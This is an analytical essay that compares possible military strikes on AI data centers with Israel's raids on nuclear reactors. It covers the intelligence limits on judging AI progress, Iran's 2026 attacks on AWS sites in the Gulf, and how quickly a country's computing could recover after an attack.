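An observer can identify a building as an AI data center and still know little about what happens inside. Companies may use the same site to experiment with models, train them and run them for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, rent much of their computing from larger firms such as Oracle and Amazon. Epoch AI finds that it is often secret who uses a given site and how much of it they use.

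Analysts can make a fair estimate of how much plutonium a reactor can produce from its power. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, said in April 2008 that al-Kibar would have produced enough for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hayden*. They can make a similar calculation for the data center at Horinger. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 81,000 of them could perform at most about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> in 90 days. But there is no formula for working out from that number what the finished model will be able to do.

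METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. A foreign government that counted only buildings, megawatts and chips would have missed most of this acceleration.

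METR had far better access than any foreign agency could expect. It saw performance data for released and unreleased models and figures on computing and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

The public has even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A government trying to persuade its allies that a rival was close to AGI would have a similar problem, because its best evidence might help other countries catch up, whereas the photographs of al-Kibar did not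 teach anyone how to build a reactor.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even without the redactions. METR writes that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret it as a whole. In 2007 the Mossad ended Israel's doubts about al-Kibar by copying photographs of the reactor, which every engineer at the site already knew about. Spying on an AI company might not settle the question in the same way, because the staff might be unsure too.

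Intelligence agencies could still use stolen information to answer narrower questions. A source on the staff could tell an agency when a training run began and how large it was, and an agency that stole a model could test it.

Without such a source, a rival mostly sees the models a company has released, and the best ones may stay internal for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That is hard to believe when the unreleased models are included, because they raise one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old pace.

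### Hayden's judgments, applied to an AI project

When Hayden briefed President Bush on al-Kibar, he had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program. Suppose a CIA director had to give a president a similar briefing on a large Chinese data center.

The director could have high confidence that the building was an AI data center. Satellite pictures of the cooling and power equipment would be almost enough to establish that, and the owner would probably have announced it.

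In 2007 Hayden was also highly confident that Syria and North Korea had worked together for about ten years. The matching judgment about the data center would be that its owner had long worked with one of China's leading AI developers. Confidence could be high if the companies had publicized their dealings, or if one company was both owner and developer. It might be only medium if the developer rented computing in secret.

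Hayden had medium confidence that North Korea had helped build this particular reactor. With a data center, the director would have to judge whether the developer was training its most advanced model at this site. Nothing outside the building would show that, and the developer might divide the work among several sites. Without a source inside the company, confidence would probably already be low.

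The final judgment would be that the training run was about to produce AGI, or some other capability the president considered intolerable. Confidence would be low even with a good source, because the developer's own staff might not know whether it would.

This "low" confidence would also be weaker than Hayden's. His analysts could not find the rest of a weapons program, but they could think of no other use for the reactor. Zenko describes a red team that was ordered to find another explanation and could suggest nothing better than a fake reactor. A red team told to find other explanations for a data center would quickly find plausible ones. The owner might be running chatbots, renting out chips or training an ordinary commercial model, and would probably be doing all three.

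The ratings would also need constant updating. In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), Hayden recalled that in the summer of 2007 analysts were preparing to lower their confidence that Iran was determined to get a bomb from high to medium. Their evidence for it was old, though nothing yet contradicted it. New information then arrived that Iran had stopped designing a warhead. Evidence about an AI model goes out of date much sooner, because its developer will probably have a better model within months.

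A Chinese official assessing an American site would have an easier job. Epoch AI's survey mostly covers American sites, many local governments in the United States put building permits online, and American companies publish long reports on their models. Delaney also expects that American developers could not stop China from following their technical work through espionage. China, which some American strategists would like to deter, may therefore know more about American AI projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones.

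### Is there anything like a reactor's start-up?

In both raids, the deadline was the day the reactor would start. Everyone agreed that startup was the event to predict, though estimates of its date varied by months.

A finished building is the easiest candidate to observe. Epoch AI watches sites from land clearing to the last roof, and it can see cooling equipment arrive. But data centers open in stages over months or years, so there may be no single day on which one is complete. An attacker also doesn't lose much by waiting until after completion, because a data center does not become radioactive when it is switched on. It will have more workers and customers after it opens, which makes an attack more harmful, but the harm grows gradually.

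New sites also follow each other quickly. Companies now go from empty land to a working data center in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while Syria had been building al-Kibar for about six years when Israel destroyed it. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a data center that looks like a decisive step when construction starts may be ordinary soon after it opens. A data center deep underground would be an exception, because once finished it could be out of reach of bombs, as with Iran's buried plants.

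The start of a training run is closer in meaning to a reactor's start-up, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. Thermal images from drones can help show that a site is operating, but they probably could not distinguish training from answering customers' questions, and a company may do both in the same building. The start is also harmless, because a model that has barely begun training can do almost nothing. The end of a run matters more, because from then on the owner can copy the weights elsewhere, and bombing the building no longer removes the model. But outsiders can't see when a run ends either, and developers save versions of a model during training, so some useful weights exist before the run is over.

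Governments could instead set the deadline by what AI can do. Anthropic has tried this for its own purposes, with an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on 5 November, almost four months later, after seeing private data. A government waiting for the same signal would have found out even later, or not at all.

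The figures were also very close to the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A gap that small would not prompt an air strike, but any numerical threshold will lead to similar disputes, which will be harder to settle if the rival government holds the numbers.

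Hendrycks and Khoja prefer automated AI research as the red line for MAIM. It is the strongest candidate because it might turn a small lead into a large one, but it arrives gradually. In July, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its staff had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output need not have risen eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) implies that output rose by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. METR found an increase of more than two times with every model it tried.

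So AI was already doing much of the work, but people were still directing it. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. A government that waits for full automation may therefore act too late. But if it treats any large contribution from AI as the trigger, its condition for attacking has already been met.

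The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney expected full automation to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Events in 2026 partly support this. The acceleration at Anthropic has lasted for months, and outsiders discerned it, but they did so because the company invited them in. Many specialists were still surprised. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A government watching a company that did not invite visitors would have less evidence.

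Forecasts are another way to set a date. By extending Anthropic's internal data, Benjamin Todd concluded that its Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Israel also relied on forecasts. Its estimates for al-Kibar ranged from September to the end of 2007, but its analysts could check them against a pump house and two water channels. Todd's forecast depends on a trend continuing, and a foreign government would have no comparable sign that it was about to come true.

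None of these events would let a leader say, as Begin did, that the opportunity to strike would close within a month. That removes one source of pressure to strike, but a leader who wanted to attack could always say that the decisive step was near, and colleagues would have no start-up date to check the claim against. Yadlin's dilemma, in which the evidence improves as the chance to strike disappears, is also different with AI, because the evidence may become convincing only after the decisive step has happened.

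### Six months from proof to strike

Israel destroyed al-Kibar almost exactly six months after the Mossad obtained the photographs. Olmert used the time to have the finding checked, to ask Bush to carry out the attack, and to wait for a smaller raid that would be less likely to start a war. Workers went on building during those months, but the evidence was still valid in September because the site held the same unfinished reactor.

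An AI project would change much more in that time. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* finds that, for recent models, this length has doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 3.3 in six months, compared with 1.8 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The faster trend may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, since they all involve coding, which developers concentrate on. But METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests faster progress. At twice the old pace, six months brings as much progress as a year used to.

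Some of the steps Israel took are also slower for AI. Amidror's team had to examine a few dozen photographs of a familiar type of reactor. METR needed 11 weeks to study one cooperating company, more than two-fifths of Israel's six months. By then, the developer might already have replaced the model the government was judging.

Israel could have struck al-Kibar in less than six months, though, because Barak kept a larger air raid ready throughout the summer. A government with plans prepared in advance could also move quickly against a data center. To do so, it would have to spend less time checking the evidence, consulting allies and giving the rival a chance to stop, which are the steps most likely to prevent a mistaken attack. Officials who start collecting evidence only when they become alarmed will probably get it too late, which is a good reason for Stokes's recommendation, in the CNAS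 report, that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best systems.

If Israel had missed the reactor's start-up in 2007, it would have faced a more dangerous target, but a Syrian bomb would still have been at least months away. The owner of a trained model, however, can start using it at once. Stokes argues that a country would still need time to turn AGI into wealth and military power, so there may be time to act after a model is trained too, but nobody knows whether that would be weeks or decades.

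### Who would notice?

American officials' slogan for al-Kibar was "No core, no war." Hayden writes in the Bangor Daily News that this meant eliminating the reactor without a general war in the eastern Mediterranean, and that CIA staff put the slogan on a coin after the raid. The administration restricted the information even among its own officials to avoid a leak that would humiliate Assad.

Israel's plan for the al-Kibar strike worked because hardly anyone knew about the reactor and no Syrian factory or household depended on it, so Syria could bury the debris and deny what it had lost.

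The owner of a destroyed commercial data center could not bulldoze the ruins before anyone saw them. The center's customers and its electricity supplier would notice the loss within minutes. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 megawatts of computing equipment, and a sudden drop of that size is hard to overlook on any power grid. Satellite photographs would follow. Epoch AI buys high-resolution pictures from commercial suppliers and can pay for a satellite to take new ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, another firm, SemiAnalysis, also uses satellite pictures to follow data centers and sells the results to companies.

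It would also have little reason to try. Assad could not complain about the raid without incriminating himself, but no treaty forbids a country to train AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training as a normal, legitimate activity and missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale". The victim would gain sympathy by publicizing the damage, and its public would then expect a response.

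Sabotage leaves more room for denial than bombing does. Customers would know that a service had failed, but not why. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a data center's connection to the power grid. A government that wanted to avoid a crisis could call the result an accident, even if it knew otherwise, and the attacker could say nothing. This is close to what Israel offered Assad, but it works only if the damage could pass for a fault. Denial also gets harder with repetition, because after several power failures at the same company, journalists and investors would start asking who was responsible.

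The nearest parallel to al-Kibar would be a secret government data center with no outside customers. Its owner could keep quiet about an attack, especially if the site broke an international agreement, though no such agreement existed in 2026. But the same secrecy would make it harder for the attacker to be sure what the site was for. There would be no permits, company statements or customers to reveal its purpose, and a military data center might be doing intelligence work or weapons simulations.

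### Lobell on resources with few other uses

Steven Lobell, a political scientist at the University of Utah who interviewed several of the Israelis involved, offers an explanation of the Osirak raid that bears on timing, certainty and secrecy. It concerns fungibility, or how easily the owner of a resource can turn it to other purposes. Unlike money, Iraq's nuclear program was not highly fungible, because a research reactor and a stock of uranium were of little use to the country's army or economy.

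Lobell argues that this shaped Israel's decisions in three ways. Israeli leaders could separate the nuclear program from the rest of Iraq's power, so they felt little pressure to take broader action against Iraq. They preferred measures that would delay the program, and they favored a preventive strike before Iraq's nuclear resources became more fungible. A finished bomb would presumably have been more fungible, since Saddam Hussein could have used it to deter Israel, threaten his neighbors or protect his army while it attacked someone else. Much of Lobell's evidence comes from interviews conducted more than thirty years after the raid. He acknowledges that these record later comments on the debates, and he compares them with statements from before the raid where he can.

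His argument is about Iraq, so extending it to AI is an inference. But computing seems to be the opposite case. The chips that train a model can also run it for hospitals, banks, software companies and armies. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of the American economy in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the AI boom. Begin could destroy Osirak without touching Iraq's army or oil industry, but destroying a major data center would also damage businesses that had nothing to do with AGI. The victim might reasonably see the strike as an attack on its whole economy. Delaney similarly warns that such an attack may look more escalatory than intended, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

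Measures short of bombing are also less selective against data centers than against reactors. The saboteurs who wrecked the French reactor cores in 1979 delayed Osirak and little else in Iraq, but restricting a country's supply of AI chips affects every use of them. Lobell's point about striking early applies differently to data centers, because their computing power can be switched between uses from the day they open. An attacker who wanted to strike before other users depended on a data center would have to do so during construction, when the evidence about its purpose would be weakest.

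Data centers would differ less from reactors if developers kept training apart from other work. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that governments might agree to make AI development infrastructure more specialized, and supporters of MAIM already want data centers in remote places. A remote site used only to train advanced models would resemble Osirak much more closely. It would be easier to judge from outside, and an attack on it would harm fewer people.

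Owners have a strong commercial reason to refuse. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion. A company that could not rent out its chips or use them to serve customers between training runs would leave much of that investment idle, partly to make its own data center a more suitable target.

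## What a strike on data centers would destroy and what could be rebuilt

In March 2026 Iran bombed data centers that Amazon used in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, the only known case of a country deliberately attacking data centers. Amazon's customers spent the next six months finding out what they could recover.

### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage in 39 regions around the world. Each region has at least three "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of each other. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, the others are supposed to carry its load. On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones "directly struck" two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to company statements reported in *Iran's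 revenge* (Chan, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems ruined more equipment.

Two of AWS's three zones in the UAE failed at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans could not cope with this. AWS leaves it to customers to keep backups farther away. Storage, databases and rented computers stopped working properly, disrupting the banks and apps that relied on them. AWS first said it would need "at least a day" to restore power and connections, then stopped giving estimates.

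Customers who could move their services elsewhere recovered much faster than the data centers did. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reported within days that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several payment and trading apps were working again, as services moved to AWS sites in Europe, Asia and the United States. EnterpriseAM had also moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand from its office systems. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. According to Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*, the UAE's central bank gave local banks temporary permission to run some cloud functions from abroad, so banks had needed legal approval as well as spare computers to move those functions.

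Amazon reported another disruption from drone activity at its Bahrain data centers on 23 March, and in April a second zone failed, taking the whole AWS region offline. At the end of that month, AWS told customers that restoration would take several months. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* noted that nobody had confirmed this and that the region was already out of service. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Bloomberg later reviewed satellite images showing damage at two sites.

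On 15 September AWS said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively" in Bahrain (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It had reached the same conclusion about one of the three UAE zones and was still working on the other two. AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and would give an update on Bahrain in early 2027, though some news reports took the data loss to mean that the data centers would never reopen. Most customers had already moved, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

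### Why this says little about stopping an AI project

Iran's Revolutionary Guards called one of the attacks on Amazon data centers retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. An Iranian news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site because of its possible role in supporting American forces. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) confirms that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, but it is not publicly known whether the attacks affected that work. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a model, and none of these reports suggests that a leading developer was training its best model at any of the sites.

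The length of the outage is also hard to interpret. Amazon had little reason to install expensive new machines while the area was still under missile attack, and it could serve its customers from dozens of other regions. A government that regarded a data center as vital would probably have tried to repair it sooner. But moving a bank's app to Europe is far easier than moving a training run, which may need hundreds of thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

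The losses hardly affected Amazon's growth. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 and had announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it wrote off the data in the Gulf.

The attacks support one fairly firm conclusion, that data stored only in the damaged zones was lost for good, while customers with copies elsewhere could resume work. The same would apply to an AI developer.

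### What an attack would remove and what it would miss

An attack on a data center can destroy the building, the chips, and the power and cooling equipment. The computing equipment accounts for most of the cost. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, replacing Colossus 2, the largest site in its survey, would cost about $47 billion.

A trained model is much easier to preserve. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. A developer that serves customers from several data centers already has a copy at each one. Bombing the site where a model was trained therefore would not destroy the model unless the developer had failed to keep a copy elsewhere.

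An unfinished model is more vulnerable than a finished one, but saved copies limit the damage. Suppose an attack destroys a site on day 60 of a 90-day training run, and the developer has been sending a copy of the model to another site once a day. The developer loses at most one day's work. If the second site has half as many chips, the remaining 30 days of training will take about 60. Without the copy, the developer would have to start again, which would take 180 days at the second site, about four months longer.

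Code and training data can also be copied. Few of the researchers work at the data center, so most would survive an attack on it and could still use what they had learned from earlier training runs. Saddam Hussein still had Jafar and other scientists after the strike on Osirak, but they had never built a reactor like it and France would not sell them another. An AI developer's staff would already have worked with the equipment they lost, so they would know what to order.

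The developer's staff would also have their existing models to help with research, as Anthropic's staff already do. But they would need chips to run those models, and after an attack the developer would have fewer chips for both research and customers.

### How much computing is in one place

Epoch AI's figures put the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world, at the equivalent of about 1.46 million H100 chips, about 18 times that of Huawei's site at Horinger. Earlier in 2026, the group put the world total at 15 million. As a rough estimate, losing Colossus 2 would therefore remove just under 10 percent of the world's AI computing.

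If the United States has between half and three-quarters of the world total, destroying Colossus 2 would eliminate between 13 and 19 percent of US computing. The actual percentage is probably lower, because companies have installed many more chips since the count. China's computing seems less concentrated. If China has a seventh of the world total, destroying Horinger would eliminate about 4 percent of its computing, although China may have larger sites that the survey missed.

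If a strike destroyed Colossus 2, its owner, SpaceXAI, would lose a much larger share of its computing than the country would. A company that rents from several suppliers is less exposed. A developer that uses a third of its chips to serve customers and loses a third of its chips in an attack could in principle keep its research at full strength by closing its service, though it would then have little income.

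How much these losses slow development depends on how fast new data centers open. Suppose a country's computing doubles every 12 months, which is slower than the seven-month doubling that Epoch AI finds for the largest single site. Suppose also that an attack destroys a share *s* of the country's computing and that new sites keep opening on schedule. After *t* months, the country has 2<sup>t/12</sup> − *s* times as much computing as it had just before the attack. It returns to its old level after 12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *s*) months.

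| Share destroyed | Time to regain the old level | Months behind the original plan after one year | Months behind after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.7 months | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 20 percent | 3.2 months | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50 percent | 7.0 months | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 90 percent | 11.1 months | 10.4 | 4.4 |

Even if an attacker destroyed everything, the country would regain its old level in 12 months, because in this example it builds as much in the next year as it has built in its whole history. Destroying a reactor erases all the years of work spent building it, while destroying a data center removes a share of a total that is about to double.

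Delaney's forecast in the debate over MAIM concerned a delay of at least six months. For a country to still be six months behind a year after the strike, by this formula, an attacker would have to destroy about 59 percent of its computing, which would mean attacking many sites. AI would probably be delayed somewhat less than computing, because researchers could keep improving their methods with the remaining chips.

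The weakest assumption is that construction would continue on schedule. Private investors pay for most data centers, and they might stop if they expected the next one to be bombed too. There may be an early sign of this in the Gulf, where OpenAI was to take 20 percent of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE. More than a year after the May 2025 announcement, it had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. But the announcement came nine months before the war, so the attacks may not be the main reason. If growth slowed so much that computing capacity doubled only every two years, each time in the second column of the table would double.

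### Shortages and export controls

A developer that lost a large site would find it easier to raise money than to buy parts. If the world adds another 15 million H100 equivalents in a year, replacing the chips in Colossus 2 would take about five weeks of global production. But other customers have already ordered those chips, so the developer would have to outbid them or wait.

Memory is scarce too. IDC, a market research firm, estimates that existing supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). The International Energy Agency also lists chip packaging, power equipment and slow grid connections as bottlenecks (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) notes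 that damaged transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace.

Shortages also make it harder to move a training run elsewhere. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. A government could overcome a shortage at home by ordering cloud companies to give the developer priority, which would leave less capacity for their other customers.

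Export controls would make losing the same chips worse for China than for the United States. An American developer can order the best chips from Nvidia and wait for delivery. A Chinese developer may not be able to replace chips that were smuggled in or bought before the rules tightened, and would then have to rely on Chinese ones. The Chinese developer's position would be the closest parallel to Iraq's after France declined to replace Osirak.

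### Borrowing from competitors

A developer can recover some lost ground by using other developers' models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights have been published, and run it on whatever chips survive. No attack could take those weights back. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, and a month later it led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). These models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a country that lost its most advanced project would fall back a few months in capability instead of starting from nothing.

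Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could narrow the remaining gap. It takes much less computing than discovering the same abilities independently. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes one American official who thinks distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, and two people familiar with the Chinese companies who call it one factor among several.

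Distillation helps only a developer that is behind, because it requires access to a better model. If China destroyed the most advanced American project, there might be no stronger model for the Americans to learn from. If the United States attacked a Chinese project, Chinese developers could still learn from American models if they had access to them. Washington would try to cut them off, but Chinese companies have so far found ways around the restrictions.

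### Data centers in other countries

Osirak had French parts, but it was in Iraq and belonged to Iraq. A Chinese developer might train a model in a third country, using American chips in a local company's data center. Chinese companies have used overseas data centers to rent Nvidia chips they could not import.

Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects that losing access to this computing power entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

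If that is right, a licensing rule could delay one of China's best developers by about six months per release. According to the table above, an attacker would have to destroy more than half of a country's computing to have a similar effect after a year. The comparison is loose because one figure is for a single company and the other is for a whole country. The source for Moonshot's expectation is also anonymous. But denying a license harms nobody, applies only to particular customers and can be reversed.

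Bombing a rented data center would mean attacking a country outside the dispute. Iran did this when it hit an American company's sites in Bahrain and the UAE, although both countries host American bases and Iran was already at war. The United States would find it much harder to justify bombing a data center in a friendly country, where American companies might own the chips or use the same building. It could press the host government instead. Israel tried that with France for six years, but Washington has more influence because the host needs American chips.

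The rule could also make China harder to pressure later. Chinese developers who can't rent abroad will put more effort into data centers at home, where they will use Chinese chips and depend less on Washington's permission. An American president who still wanted to stop a Chinese project would then have targets only inside a nuclear-armed country.

### Would a struck country respond as Iraq did?

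After losing Osirak, Iraq put more people and money into a hidden program while inspectors monitored the ruins. A country that lost a large data center would have similar reasons to invest in a hidden program, but it would not have the same means of doing so.

The American effort probably could not grow much larger, since companies are already spending as much as they can raise, but China's might, because by Stokes's account AGI is not yet its main goal. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center to prevent AGI, Chinese leaders would have their best evidence yet that the Americans considered AGI decisive. Such an attack could give China's effort the sense of purpose that Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq's nuclear program after the 1981 strike, and China is far more capable than Iraq was.

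Either government could also give the leading developer chips that now run ordinary services. Both have large numbers of these chips, and an attack would provide the political justification for reassigning them. Iraq had no such reserve and had to build its enrichment plants almost from nothing.

Concealment would be harder than it was for Iraq. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. A country could also replace a site the size of Colossus 2 with 15 smaller ones of about 83 megawatts each, which Epoch AI's survey might miss. But each would use about 400 times as much power as the small centrifuge plant that worried nuclear experts. Splitting a training run across 15 sites would also require very fast links and would probably slow the run. Intelligence agencies might lose track of which sites belonged to the project, but they would probably find most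 of the buildings.

The project inside the buildings would be easier to hide. No international inspectors visit AI data centers, so outsiders rely on information disclosed voluntarily through building permits, company announcements, published models and occasional reviews like METR's. A government that had just been attacked would probably classify much of this information and move its best developers under military protection. It might also drop safety testing that involved outsiders. An attacker that struck to gain time to make AI safer would then know less about the most dangerous project than it did before the strike.

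### How long an attacker could keep a rival behind

One simulation of attacks on American and Chinese computing gave results similar to those of the simple formula above. It extended forecasts of computing growth, estimated how much computing and AI research assistants speed up software progress, and removed different amounts of computing. Even when an attacker destroyed 90 percent of existing computing, new capacity soon made up for most of the loss.

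Attacks on chip production caused peak delays almost ten times as long as attacks on data centers, because most of the chips a country will ever use have not been made yet. But they worked best years before anyone had built a dangerous model, when a government would have the weakest evidence for attacking. By the time the evidence was good, the rival had already installed most of the chips it needed. Yadlin's dilemma about reactors is similar, with the loading of fuel corresponding to the installation of chips.

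The struck country's government could nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip production by giving nine-tenths of the surviving computing to the leading developer. After some of the lighter attacks, this left the developer with more computing than it would otherwise have had.

In the simulation, an attack in the last year before superintelligence would have arrived delayed it by three years at most. That result depends on the assumption that AI will greatly speed up AI research, so that better software makes up for missing hardware. If software progress is slower, attacks would cause longer delays. The simulation also assumes that the struck country keeps building no matter what. A country whose investors pulled out, or whose government took the attack as a reason to negotiate, would be set back further than the simulation predicts.

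The longest delays came when the attacker kept destroying nine-tenths of all new computing every month. Israel struck Osirak and al-Kibar only once each. Iran's attacks on data centers in Bahrain continued from March to July, but they took place during a war and against a country that did not bomb Iran's data centers in return. Neither the United States nor China could expect to bomb the other's new data centers month after month without having its own bombed.
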